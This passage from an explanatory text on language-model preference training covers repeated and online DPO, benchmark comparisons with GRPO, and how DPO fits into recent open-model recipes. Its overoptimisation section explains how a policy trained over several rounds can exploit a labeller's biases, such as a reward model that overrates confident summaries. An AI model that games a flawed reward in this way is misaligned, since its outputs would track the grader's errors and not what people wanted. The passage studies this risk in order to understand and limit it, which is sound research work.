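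PPO needed a lot of tuning to reach these figures. With a small batch size and none of the refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, fewer than repeated DPO. It also failed to beat supervised fine-tuning on APPS with a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what well-tuned PPO could do in 2024 than of what DPO could have done with equal tuning.

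### Repeated and online DPO

Repeated DPO, which did so well in the safety experiment, replaces the fixed dataset with a cycle:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have a labeller score them. The labeller may be a person, a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer.
3. Form a pair from a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and skip prompts where all the answers score the same.
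4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss for a set number of updates.
5. Sample from the updated model and repeat.

If the model samples new answers after every update, the method is usually called online DPO. If it samples them in a few long rounds, the method is called iterative DPO. Either way, an answer that the model has recently begun to write can appear in a pair and be labelled as the worse one. Sampling new answers corrects answer shift but not prompt shift, because the developer still chooses the prompts.

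Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recently the model needs to have generated the answers it trains on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on requests people sent to ChatGPT, where a reward model scored them. They also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

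| | Maths (Math500), % correct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO on answers sampled once, before training | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| New answers after every 100 updates | 58.9 | – |
| New answers after every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| New answers after every 5 updates | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58–59 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58–59 | 75.2 |

The ordinary DPO run also used the model's own answers, so this experiment isolates the effect of generating new ones during training. Doing so added about five points in maths and up to 30 on general requests. In maths, generating new answers every 100 updates was enough, and the differences between the methods that repeatedly did so are within the margin of error. DPO with new answers matched GRPO in maths and beat it on general requests, a very different result from the contests of 2024. But the gains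 were smaller and the problems easier than in contest programming, and the starting model was already well trained.

Most of the extra computation goes to generating answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and another 8 for generation. Updating the generation machines less often makes this easier to organise, because they don't have to wait for the latest weights.

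The cycle doesn't fix everything. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy is too limited to be optimal, online DPO can perform worse than RLHF, even with a specially designed sampling method. When the reward model has exactly the same limitations as the policy, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and RLHF. Fresh answers can also be too similar to each other. In the refusal experiment described earlier, the models had written all the answers themselves, and DPO still made them refuse less.

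### Overoptimising the labeller

With a fixed dataset, the labels are finished before training begins, so the policy cannot search for a labeller's mistakes. In repeated DPO, the policy generates new answers each round and is trained on the labeller's preferences among them. If the labeller is a reward model that overrates confident summaries, each round trains the policy to produce more of them. Repeated DPO therefore brings back the risk of overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF.

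A detail of the procedure can make it worse. Many developers, including Xu and colleagues, replace the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round. Suppose the labeller's reward $r$ stays the same and each round reaches its best policy. After $n$ rounds the policy is then

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(n\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the best policy for a single round with β divided by $n$. In the bridge example at a β of 1, where the reference model writes the cautious summary 20% of the time and its reward is one point higher, one round raises the share to 40% and four rounds raise it to 93%. This is welcome if the labeller is right. If the labeller prefers the wrong summary, four rounds strengthen the mistake just as much. Keeping the original reference model throughout prevents this, at the price of slower change.

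The choice of labeller matters even before overoptimisation begins. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, which had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 after one round of DPO, and trained it for two more rounds. The win rate rose to 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the pairs, but to only 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward was used. The second of these rounds added almost nothing in either case. They warn of overoptimisation, but two rounds were too few to test for it.

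The same caution applies to Lanchantin and colleagues' results on general requests. A reward model labelled the pairs and chose the best checkpoint, and GPT-4 judged the answers. GPT-4 is a different model from the labeller, but both may favour the same style. GPT-4o, which they used as a second judge, gave lower win rates. The gains in maths are more reliable, because style has much less effect on a program that compares final answers, though the program can still accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

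### DPO in current training recipes

Recent open models tend to use DPO as one stage among several. Olmo 3 (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on the pairs of strong and weak Qwen answers described earlier, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that include maths and code with checkable answers. SmolLM 3 (2025) has no reinforcement learning stage and ends its preference training with a variant of DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues combined maths problems checked by a program with general requests scored by a reward model in a single training run. The mixture gave better average results across both kinds of task than training on either alone.

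Olmo 3 is trained with DPO on stored pairs first, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. This later stage can correct a shift in the model's answers that DPO introduced, but only on the tasks it covers. If those tasks are mostly maths and code, a habit that DPO taught the model in summarising news may remain unchanged.
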